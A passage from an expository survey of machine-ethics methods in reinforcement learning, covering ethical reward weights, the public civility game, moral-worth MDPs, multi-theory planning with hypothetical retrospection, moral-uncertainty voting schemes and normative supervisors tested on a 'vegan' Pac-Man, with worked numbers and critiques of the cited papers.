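| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then choose | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire and otherwise take the short route. At even odds, however, the long route scores 0.1 higher than asking on their values. Their value for the long route, 5.7, is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty for losing the object. Including the penalty lowers the long route to 5.2 and asking to 5.35, so asking is better. The short-route values are also inconsistent, because 6.5 is calculated as if the object gets out even when the robot burns, and −11 as if it does not. If the object never gets out when the robot burns, the long route is best whatever the person prefers, so there is no reason to ask. Whether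 the robot consults anyone depends on details like these, which a designer could easily overlook.

Exact solutions are also infeasible for large problems, and the paper leaves open who should teach the machine and what it should do when teachers disagree. Research on learning values from people continues, for example in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

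### From a moral value to a reward

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) starts from a written definition of moral value, because an agent that learns from human behaviour picks up human habits, which may not be ethical, and acquires no explicit norms. The paper defines a moral value as a set of norms, which forbid, permit or require actions, together with a function that rates actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in its favour). It includes the ratings because some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory.

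They turn the definition into a reward as follows:

- R_N(s, a) is −1 for each norm that action a violates in state s, and 0 if it violates none.
- R_E(s, a) is the action's rating if the rating is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- The ethical reward is R_N + R_E.

An ethical policy never violates a norm and earns the most praise (R_E) possible. An ethical-optimal policy is an ethical policy that does best at the agent's own task compared with other ethical policies.

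This definition removes the distinction that motivated the ratings. Charity is supposed to go beyond duty, but under the definition, a policy that skips a praiseworthy act to save time is not ethical, even if it breaks no norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition seems too restrictive, but defend it as a tradeoff for a formal guarantee.

### A weight that makes every optimal policy ethical

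The guarantee concerns a step that Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, call ethical embedding. They begin with a multi-objective MDP, which gives the agent a separate reward for each objective. They then combine the task reward R₀ with the ethical rewards, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the total:

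R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

Their theorem states that if at least one ethical policy exists, some weight w makes every optimal policy for R ethical-optimal. To see why, let V₀\* and V_e\* be the task value and ethical value of an ethical-optimal policy, and let V₀ and V_e be those of an unethical one. The unethical policy has the lower total once

w > (V₀ − V₀\*) / (V_e\* − V_e)

The denominator is positive because the unethical policy has less ethical value. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any positive weight above it is enough.

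For the delivery robot at the kerb, suppose a norm forbids crossing fast. Crossing fast has a task value of 0 and an ethical value of −1, while waiting has values of −10 and 0. The ratio of the task value lost by waiting to the ethical value gained is (0 + 10) / (0 + 1) = 10, so any weight on ethical value above 10 makes the robot wait. The robot's choice flips suddenly at this threshold. Such flips hampered the experts in Svegliato and colleagues' user study, but they are useful here because the norm allows no violations.

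To find the smallest weight, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one weight. It then compares the two policies in this set with the highest ethical values. The threshold is the weight at which their totals are equal.

The theorem's main assumption is that "ought implies can", meaning that at least one policy obeys every norm and also earns the maximum praise. If the most praiseworthy act requires breaking a norm, no policy is ethical and the theorem doesn't apply. In the sum R_N + R_E, one strongly praiseworthy act could then cancel one violation. The theorem also wouldn't cover Limarga and colleagues' fire robot, which could prevent either injuries or damage but not both, if norms forbade allowing either. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set such dilemmas aside, borrowing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a true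 dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would.

The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, so it applies only if the agent finds one. They add that constrained MDPs cannot express this kind of priority between objectives, but "the best task performance among ethical policies" is itself a constraint of the kind Svegliato and colleagues use. The practical advantage of the weight is that the agent can learn with any standard single-reward algorithm.

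### The public civility game

In the public civility game, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take a longer route and put it in a bin. The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 at every other step. In the 2021 version, hitting the other agent costs 10 and using the bin earns 10. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

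| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 3.67 | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, but don't seek praise | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.29 |

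The first policy is best up to a weight of 0.24, where 4.67 − 10w equals 2.27. The second is best from 0.24 to 0.7, where 0.59 + 2.4w equals 2.27. The third is best above 0.7.

The weight needed depends on the scale of the ethical rewards. The 2022 version uses rewards of 1 and −1, so the weight has to exceed 7 instead of 0.7. An agent using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, learned to use the bin, and its results settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The account of this experiment mistakenly gives the weight as 0.71 and the final ethical value as 2.4, which are correct for rewards of 10. With rewards of 1 and a weight of 0.71, throwing the garbage would be the best policy by a wide margin.

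The threshold also depends on the map, so a designer who moves the bin has to compute the weight again. The learning agent had a discount factor of 0.7, under which a reward of 10 that arrives four steps later is worth 2.4. If the praise came eight steps later, it would be worth only 0.58, and the weight would have to exceed 2.9 even if the longer trip carried no extra penalty.

Larger environments are harder still. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) trains five agents on a 16 × 32 grid, compared with two agents on a 3 × 4 grid in earlier work. The agents gather apples to survive and can donate spare ones. The paper uses deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate values and choose actions. This method handles large environments but loses the guarantee, because the networks may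 not find an optimal policy.

Their algorithm first trains the agents with a very large weight to obtain ethical behaviour, then looks for the smallest weight that reproduces it. The results for one agent show why a smaller weight is preferable:

| Weight | Task value | Ethical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −170.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | −180.3 | 20.7 |
| Very large | −250.1 | 20.1 |

The agent loses one point and receives an ethical reward of 0.7 for each donation, so weighting the ethical reward by 1.6 gives each donation a net gain of 0.12. The very large weight lowered the agent's task score by another 70 points without making it behave more ethically.

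### Avoiding harm before doing good

If a reward function adds praise and penalties together, good deeds can offset bad ones. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) keeps them separate. The designer labels each value, such as prudence or greed, as positive, negative or neutral, and records whether each transition promotes or demotes it. The reward is a list of four counts: good caused, harm caused, good undone and harm repaired. The team does not add all four counts together, because they can conflict and the right balance between them is subjective.

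Instead, the agent first finds the policies that minimise

expected harm caused − (1 − ε) × expected harm repaired

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Among these, it picks those that do the most good, with a deduction for good undone. Because repair never earns full credit, harming someone and then making up for it is worse than doing no harm, a difference that Limarga and colleagues' principles could not register.

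In the paper's example, the first policy causes two harms and three goods. The second causes two harms, repairs one of them and causes two goods. The third causes one harm and two goods. With ε = 0.1, their harm scores are 2, 1.1 and 1, so the third is best, although the first does the most good.

The paper describes this as preferring the policies that cause the least harm, but whether it does so depends on ε. When ε is 0.1, a policy that causes three harms and repairs them all scores 0.3, which beats a policy that causes a single harm and leaves it unrepaired. When ε is 0.9, the first policy scores 2.7 and loses. All values also have the same importance, so a minor rudeness and a death could each count as one harm. The team leaves ranking the values to future work.

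### Where the numbers come from

All these methods require somebody to choose the rewards. In *ME* (short for "modelled-ethics"), Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) compared rewards that a programmer set by hand with rewards taken from models that specialists already use. Simulated drones had to deliver disaster aid, cross a game reserve without frightening the animals, or bring a defibrillator to a patient. The team built five grids for each task and tested six reward functions on each grid, five set by hand and one based on a model, for 90 experiments in total.

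The reward in the defibrillator task uses a published formula, 0.549 × t^(−0.584), for the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest when defibrillation comes after t minutes. Survival falls from about 55 to 37 percent between the first and second minutes, but only from 14.3 to 13.5 percent between the tenth and eleventh. The formula lets the reward reflect this difference, whereas a fixed penalty per minute would treat the two delays as equal.

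Results from the hand-set rewards varied widely with the numbers chosen. In the game reserve, the model-based drone disturbed no animals on any grid, while the hand-set drones often disturbed some. In the disaster task, the model-based drone relieved more total damage than the average hand-set drone on four of five grids, though some hand-set drones did better. In the defibrillator task, it only equalled the best hand-set drone.

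One programmer wrote all the hand-set rewards, which Rigley and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The comparison also favoured the models, because the team judged the drones largely by the same formulas used to set the model-based rewards. Researchers still have to make moral choices when they use a model. For the disaster reward, the team had to decide how to weigh different harms, which disaster data could not settle. They multiplied predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage, so a 10 percent rise in financial damage counts as much as a 10 percent rise in deaths.

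A newer driving system takes most of its values from people's judgements. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses this reward:

R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

R_base covers safety, R_learned is a neural network's estimate of what human annotators prefer, and R_explicit contains penalties based on moral theories. The paper calls the safety rules "hard", but no term in a weighted sum is a hard constraint. With weights of 0.3 on R_base and 0.7 on R_learned, a safety penalty of 10 subtracts 3 points and a learned preference worth 5 adds 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

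By default λ is 0, which switches the explicit penalties off. When λ is 1, one of them deducts 100 points for deliberately using a pedestrian as an obstacle. The car could still do this to avoid other penalties, although the paper argues that it never will because 100 is more than any reward it could gain. Another explicit term penalises each expected injury. If that penalty were 30 points per injury, the car would hit one pedestrian to spare five others, because it would lose 130 points for hitting the one and 150 for hitting the five.

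### What a single number hides

A total doesn't show which considerations produced it. In the 2021 civility game, at a weight of exactly 0.7, the policy that only avoids hitting the other agent and the policy that uses the bin both have a total of 2.27, so an auditor who sees only that figure cannot tell which policy the agent is following.

Defenders of numerical ethics can reply that a reward function makes trade-offs more explicit than most human decisions do. Anyone who reads the 2022 formula can see that one strongly praiseworthy act offsets one violation, and can object. Checking the driving reward in the same way reveals the case of the pedestrian. An instruction to "balance safety and speed" is less definite, so it is harder for critics to test.

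The reply succeeds when designers keep the components separate and publish them. The two civility policies are easy to tell apart by their component values, (2.27, 0, 0) and (0.59, 0, 2.4), so a system that logs all three numbers can also add them up without losing information.

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that inferred rewards from demonstrations and then trained what they called an ethical policy. One of the learned weights concerned eating ghosts in a game. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the system has no moral reward function, and therefore no basis for classifying any of its behaviour as moral. The largest term in *The Ethical Decision Head* raises a similar problem. Readers can see its weight of 0.7 but not the annotators' moral reasons, because the network returns only a score.

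## Several moral theories and uncertain outcomes

A reward function commits the machine to one measure of good behaviour, which people with different moral views may not accept. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that can use several moral theories at once, chosen by owners, regulators or the people affected. The planner also accounts for the probabilities of outcomes, unlike the earlier method for the failing aircraft, which compared plans without them.

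### The Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process

The model keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, and adds a starting state and a fixed number of steps. In place of the reward function it has three components:

- moral considerations, which are kinds of morally relevant information, such as utility or whether someone has broken the law;
- moral theories, which use the considerations to compare policies;
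- a ranking, which gives each theory a priority and allows ties.

For each consideration, the designer specifies which values it can take, what each transition contributes, how contributions combine with probabilities, and which values are better. The values need not be numbers. For utility, they are real numbers that combine into an expected total. For an absolute ban on stealing, the only values are "violated" and "not violated", and a policy counts as violating the ban if it has any chance of leading to a theft.

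If the designer ranks one theory above another, the higher-ranked theory's preference between two policies takes precedence. Kolker and colleagues settle conflicts between tied theories with a method taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

### Judging a decision from each possible outcome

Under standard expected utility maximisation, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is as bad as certainly killing one person. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, objected that people rarely stand by this reasoning after an accident. Companies, for example, seldom defend a disaster as an acceptable part of maximising total utility.

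Hansson instead proposes imagining each possible outcome and asking, from that standpoint, whether the decision was right given what the person knew and valued when making it. If a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building and it never rings, the decision was still right, because there might have been a fire. This is different from avoiding regret. Someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, but the refusal may have been sensible at the time.

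A good choice is acceptable from every such standpoint. If no option is, Hansson recommends choosing the one whose least defensible outcome is easiest to defend.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the idea into a procedure for single choices, and the 2025 paper extends it to policies. For each policy, the program lists the possible histories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each history it creates an argument that the policy was the right choice even though it led there. An argument for policy π from history h "attacks" an argument for policy π′ from history h′ if some theory answers yes to both of these questions:

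- Is h better than h′?
- Did π have better prospects than π′ at the start?

The second question protects a sensible decision that had bad luck. A higher-ranked theory blocks the attack if it prefers π′ to π.

A policy's "non-acceptability" is the total probability of the histories whose arguments are attacked. The program selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, so it always returns a policy, whereas Svegliato and colleagues' constraint can exclude every policy.

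If utility is the only theory, this procedure always picks the policy with the highest expected utility. That policy scores 0 because nothing can attack it when no other policy has higher expected utility. Any policy with lower expected utility has at least one history that is worse than some history of the best policy, so it scores more than 0. Hansson's objection about the 1,000 deaths therefore applies to this version of his own method. The procedure gives different answers from expected utility maximization only when there are several theories, or a theory that isn't about expected utility.

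### The lost insulin

Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. His next delivery comes in two hours. In each hour he waits, he dies with probability 0.6, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4², or 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

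Let each death have a utility of −10. The expected utilities are:

- stealing: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5
- waiting throughout: 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4

Hal could also wait an hour and then steal, which has an expected utility of −8. The planner discards this policy before the argument stage because it breaks the same ban as stealing immediately and has a lower expected utility.

Stealing has the better expected utility, so only arguments for stealing can attack on grounds of utility. The history in which Hal steals and both live attacks the two in which he waits and dies, which have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.24. It can't attack the history in which he waits and survives, because nobody dies there either. Waiting therefore scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84.

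Now add the duty not to steal. Waiting never involves a theft and stealing always does, so every history of stealing comes under attack and its score is 1. The verdict depends on the ranking:

| Ranking | Score for waiting | Score for stealing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility alone | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| Utility above the duty | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| Duty above utility | 0 | 1 | wait |
| Tied | 0.84 | 1 | wait |

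The tie strongly favours the duty, although it looks neutral. Stealing scores 1 however much good it does, because the theft is certain. If stealing were sure to save both people and waiting left Hal a one-in-a-million chance, waiting would score 0.999999 and still be chosen.

The same thing happened in the 2023 paper, where a university library system could recommend a book to a student who had left revision until the night before a test. All the other students had borrowed the book. Recommending it would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but would misuse the other students' data. When a duty against such misuse was ranked equally with utility, every argument for recommending the book came under attack, so the system did not recommend it. It would have made the same choice even if the recommendation guaranteed a pass. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that combining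 incompatible theories can produce "worst of both worlds" solutions.

The score also does not measure how bad an outcome is. An attacked history in which both people die adds no more to the score than an equally likely one in which somebody is slightly worse off. Hansson's fallback rule does depend on how serious the failing is.

The diagram in the 2025 paper counts each attacked history once, which gives the scores above, but the printed formula counts every attack. Three histories of waiting attack each history of stealing, so stealing scores 3 by the formula, while waiting still scores 0.84. The verdict is the same here, but under the formula it depends on how finely the designer divides up the outcomes. If "both live" were split into four histories with slightly different utilities, each would attack the deaths from waiting. Waiting would then score 3.36, and Hal would steal.

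### The same dilemma in smaller steps

For the experiments, Kolker and colleagues lengthened the story to 200 minutes in steps of 10 minutes. Hal now dies with probability 0.6 at every step without insulin. He has to get to Carla's house, with a 0.2 chance of arrest, and search it. He may leave money, and a large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin. Once she has lost her insulin, Carla dies with probability 0.1 at each step. Hal's and Carla's welfare are separate theories:

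| Theories and ranking | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla tied | steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla above Hal | wait | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal above Carla | steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Hal, Carla and the duty not to steal, all tied | steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| As above, but theft is allowed if Hal covers the cost | steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

The paper lists the last run as ranking Hal above Carla, but its score fits a tie.

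With the duty tied, Hal waits in the short example and steals in the long one. The scores suggest that he steals in the long one because the duty adds only 0.128 to the score for stealing, while nearly all histories in which he waits come under attack. If he waits, his chance of surviving all 20 steps is about 1 in 90 million. The 0.128 is the chance that he avoids arrest and survives two steps (0.8 × 0.4²). In most histories where he tries to steal, he dies or the police catch him before he takes anything, so he doesn't violate the duty. The duty therefore counts for less when the theft is likely to fail, which is odd for a ban that is supposed to be absolute.

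Kolker and colleagues suggest that the score of 0.109 in the first row probably comes from histories in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their own results, however, suggest that it comes from the attacks made on Carla's behalf, because the score falls to 0 when Hal's welfare outranks hers, and that ranking blocks only those attacks.

All the runs, including two with a limit on costs, took between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, averaged over five repetitions. In another version of the paper, Kolker and colleagues give 52.1 to 77.0 milliseconds for the same configurations. These times are weak evidence about larger problems, because there were only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search, which is designed to skip unpromising ones, still examined at least 243 of them. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the team recommends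 the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

The runs with a cost limit use an extension of the model that adds a goal and a budget. Without a budget, a machine that invests a company's money might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. The planner first discards policies whose expected cost exceeds the budget, which may include the most ethical policy. It then minimises non-acceptability among the rest and, if several policies remain, picks the one with the lowest expected cost. Svegliato and colleagues' system uses the opposite order, discarding immoral policies first and then optimising the task.

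### Credences and votes

A ranking can put one theory above another or tie them, but it can't express 60 percent confidence in one and 40 percent in the other. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, instead give each theory i a credence Cᵢ, the degree of belief that the designer has in it. The credences add up to 1. Each theory also has a function Wᵢ that scores transitions as a reward function does. The obvious way to combine them is to add up the scores, weighted by credence:

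R = Σ CᵢWᵢ

The theories have no common unit, so the agent's choice can depend on the arbitrary scale used for each theory's scores. For example, an agent may be able to divert a trolley from five people towards one. Under utilitarianism, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. Under a deontological theory that counts only harm the agent causes, they score −1 and 0. With equal credences, diverting has the higher total, because it scores 4 more than doing nothing under utilitarianism and only 1 less under deontology. But scores of −10 and 0 would express the same deontological preference. On that scale, diverting scores 10 less under deontology, and the agent does nothing.

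Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its scale. They tried two voting schemes in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

In Nash voting, the program trains a separate learning agent for each theory. Every agent gets the same number of votes per episode and can cast them for or against any action. The program multiplies each agent's votes by its theory's credence and performs the action with the highest total. The scale each theory uses to value outcomes no longer affects the result, but the agents learn to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, each agent casts all its votes for its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins however many people are on the track. When one set of votes had to cover two dilemmas, the agents began to save votes for the dilemma with more at stake.

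Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In one test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large and the credences in the two theories are close, but apart from minor artefacts, the agent never did so under Nash voting. Training was often unstable too.

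Variance voting removes the tactics by computing each theory's votes from its actual preferences. In state s, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total score under theory i if the agent takes action a in state s, and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. The divisor σᵢ measures how much the theory's scores typically vary between actions in the states that the agent meets. If the first trolley problem is treated as a single choice with equal credences, and X varies evenly from 1 to 10, as it did in training, then σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, and the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. Multiplying the deontological scores by 10 also multiplies their σ by 10, so the threshold does not change. Variance voting also chose the compromise when credences were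 similar.

Its weakness is that an option no theory favours can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, with scores of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. In the single-choice version, this raises the two values of σ to about 140 and 4.5, and the threshold for diverting the trolley rises to about 32 people. The agent never chooses doomsday, but its presence greatly reduces the weight of the utilitarian preference between the other two actions. Nash voting did not have this problem in their test. Some such defect is unavoidable, because Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic voting system can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid making one voter a dictator.

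Sequences of actions add another problem. In one grid world, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Ordinary Q-learning estimates each theory's future score as if that theory alone will choose the next action. This makes the utilitarian vote for lying too strong, so the agent often lies to the guard but then doesn't push the man, which is worse than doing nothing according to the deontological theory and no better according to the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by basing the estimates on the action that the combined vote will select.

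Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should also vary with the situation. For example, a small rescue robot with little time to calculate should rely less on predictions about distant consequences. Their method can adjust the credences separately for each action, and they prove that the robot may then choose an option that is worse under every theory. In their example, the robot can enter a room on the left or right. Left scores 1 and right scores 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under the other. If the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot goes right.

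Szabo and Modgil defend such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears in the combined data. The defence is weak in this example because the reversal depends on where the second theory's scale happens to start. Subtracting 3 from both of that theory's scores leaves its preference unchanged, but the totals become 1 and 0 and the robot goes left.

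### What the designer still has to decide

The Multi-Moral MDP lets a designer enter the theft as a yes-or-no fact and the deaths as numbers, without assigning the theft a utility or turning Hal's odds into logical sentences. But the theft and the deaths still conflict when the planner has to choose, and how that conflict is resolved depends on the ranking, the attack rule and the method of counting. In the voting schemes, it depends on the credences and the divisor σ.

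The model also uses only a small part of what logic offers. Its duties are labels that the designer attaches to transitions, and the program can't derive one duty from another or detect that two are inconsistent. This limitation affects the version that allows theft with compensation, which counts a theft as no violation if Hal covers the cost. Under a contrary-to-duty obligation, the theft would still be wrong and Hal would also have a duty to pay. Including both versions of the ban as tied theories would come closer to this, since a theft without payment would break two rules and a theft with payment only one.

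Expressing the choice as a ranking is still useful because a ranking is short and people can debate it. A hospital's ethics committee could discuss whether a patient's life outranks the law against theft, and the planner could show the committee the verdict under each answer. The committee would be much less likely to notice that ranking the two equally makes Hal wait if the theft is certain to succeed but lets him steal if he will probably die on the way.

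## Rule-based reasoners attached to learning agents

Kolker and colleagues' planner cannot derive one duty from another. Hybrid systems use a logic to derive duties from one another and a numerical learner to choose the action. A group at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) developed several of these systems and tests its systems on the arcade game Pac-Man.

In the group's version, Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that wander at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost catches it. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. Noothigattu and colleagues had earlier added a norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. In this "vegan" game, the norm conflicts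 directly with the reward for eating them.

### One move, step by step

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached a "normative supervisor" to a Pac-Man agent that had already learned to play for points. The supervisor sits between the code that reads the game state and the learned policy. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes the supervisor in more detail and tests it on harder norms.

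Suppose Pac-Man is at cell (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5), two cells to the north. The supervisor handles the next move as follows:

1. It translates the state into facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5), scared(ghost).
2. It generates rules that define the abstract terms for this position. One of them is pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → inNorthRange, because the ghost could step into the cell that Pac-Man would enter by going north.
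3. It adds the norm itself as a defeasible rule without conditions: ⇒ O¬eat.
4. It adds a rule that connects the norm to the controls: scared, inNorthRange, O¬eat ⇒ O¬North. In this position, moving north counts as eating the ghost.
5. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives O¬North, and the supervisor deletes North from the list of possible moves.
6. The policy chooses the remaining move with the highest expected score.

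Pac-Man cannot predict where the ghost will go, so the rules forbid any move that might lead to eating the ghost. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

### When no move complies

Sometimes the prover derives that every move is forbidden, including standing still, typically when Pac-Man is in a passage with a scared ghost on each side. The supervisor then tests each possible move by adding a fact that the move is obligatory and running the prover again. The move's score is the number of rules that apply minus the number that the new fact defeats. The supervisor returns the move or moves with the highest score, and the policy chooses if several tie. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wanted to resolve conflicts among the commands of the Vedas by preferring the command that clashes with the fewest others.

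Counting violated rules ignores how serious each violation is. In Dennis and colleagues' example of a failing aircraft, this method could favour endangering one person over committing three minor violations. The count also depends on how the designer writes the norms, since a ban written as two rules counts twice.

Neufeld and colleagues offer a proof that vegan Pac-Man can run out of permitted moves only between two ghosts or in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. The proof assumes that each ghost blocks only one direction. But a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man can reach two of the cells next to Pac-Man, so at a junction beside an open area, two ghosts could rule out every move.

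The scoring can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation. The team added a norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They then replayed a position from the violation log in which West, East and Stop all broke the ban on eating ghosts. West and East now broke two norms and Stop only one, so the supervisor returned Stop. This required rewriting the rules that connect moves to eating, because the original ones could pass on only prohibitions.

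### Violations and scores

The 2022 tests used two learned policies. The "hungry" one had learned to chase scared ghosts, and the "safe" one had learned to avoid all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. Each row covers 1,000 games:

| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
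| None | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| None | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Vegetarian (only blue ghosts protected) | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, and never eat a power pellet | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around power pellets | hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |
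| Vegan until the first violation, then anything | hungry | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then only that colour | hungry | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 | 0.043 |

The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts the hungry policy ate from 1.74 to 0.043 per game without reducing its wins. The score fell by 398 points, about 340 of them because it ate fewer ghosts. But the safe policy, which has no norms, ate 0.067 ghosts per game and scored the same. Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man, which was trained to comply, ate 0.03. The supervisor's advantages over these two agents are that it logs each position in which no move complied and that a designer can change its norms without retraining the policy.

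The ban on power pellets shows the main weakness of filtering moves one at a time, which is that the policy doesn't account for the supervisor blocking a move. Pac-Man can win without eating power pellets, yet it lost most games under the ban. The policy keeps steering Pac-Man toward a pellet, and when the supervisor blocks the last step, the policy's second-ranked move may be to stop. Pac-Man can then stand next to the pellet until a ghost catches it.

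In the last two rows, a violation lifts part of the ban. Neufeld and colleagues counted 55 and 57 violations and suggest that the extra rewards taught the learner to get itself trapped more often. The evidence for this is weak, because the learner ate 43 ghosts in the ordinary vegan game, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### The same norms as an answer set program

In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) replaced the defeasible logic with answer set programming, which Tummala and Inclezan's planner also uses. They encoded norms as weak constraints, which the solver may violate. Each constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total weight of violated constraints at the highest level before considering the next. They first tested the encoding on puzzles from deontic logic, including contrary-to-duty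 cases, and then connected it to the same Pac-Man agent.

In the vegan game, their version ate 0.031 ghosts per game instead of 0.043 and won 91.2 percent of games instead of 90.7. The average running time fell substantially, from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds, but the difference between 31 and 43 ghosts in 1,000 games could again be due to chance.

The vegetarian comparison is misleading because Hatschka and colleagues compare their 1,000 games with an earlier supervisor run of only 100. Their agent ate 0.001 blue ghosts per game and won 90.6 percent of games, while the supervised agent ate 0.01 and won 94 percent. They attribute their lower win rate to their agent's preference for losing over eating a ghost. But in the supervisor's own run of 1,000 games, the supervised agent ate no blue ghosts and won 89.3 percent, so the two 1,000-game runs show neither a lower win rate nor an ethical improvement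 for the newer agent.

The "weak vegan" game ranks its norms by priority. Protecting the blue ghost has the highest priority. Below it are a ban on eating the orange ghost, which lapses once Pac-Man has eaten any ghost, and a duty to stop for one move after eating. Pac-Man ate 2 blue and 43 orange ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 13 and 18 under the plain vegan norms. The total rose from 31 to 45, but the solver protected the blue ghost more often.

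### Violations as a second objective

A learner can avoid traps only if it learns about the norms during training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore uses the prover to produce a second reward:

R_N(s, a) = p if the prover derives O¬a in state s, and 0 otherwise

Here the punishment, p, is a negative number. The prover determines which transitions are penalized, so designers don't have to choose them by hand. The goal, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defined, is to find the policy that does best at the task among those with the best ethical value.

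Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. Changing the punishment for each violation from p to q multiplies every policy's ethical value by the same positive number, q/p, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Neufeld sets p to −1.

The theorem is correct, but it still leaves some work to the designer. If a learner adds the two rewards, the designer must choose a weight for the ethical one, and must double that weight if the punishment is halved. The same dependence appeared in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' civility game. Only a learner that gives compliance strict priority needs no weight. The theorem also applies only when all violations carry the same punishment, so it doesn't help the designer decide how much worse one violation is than another.

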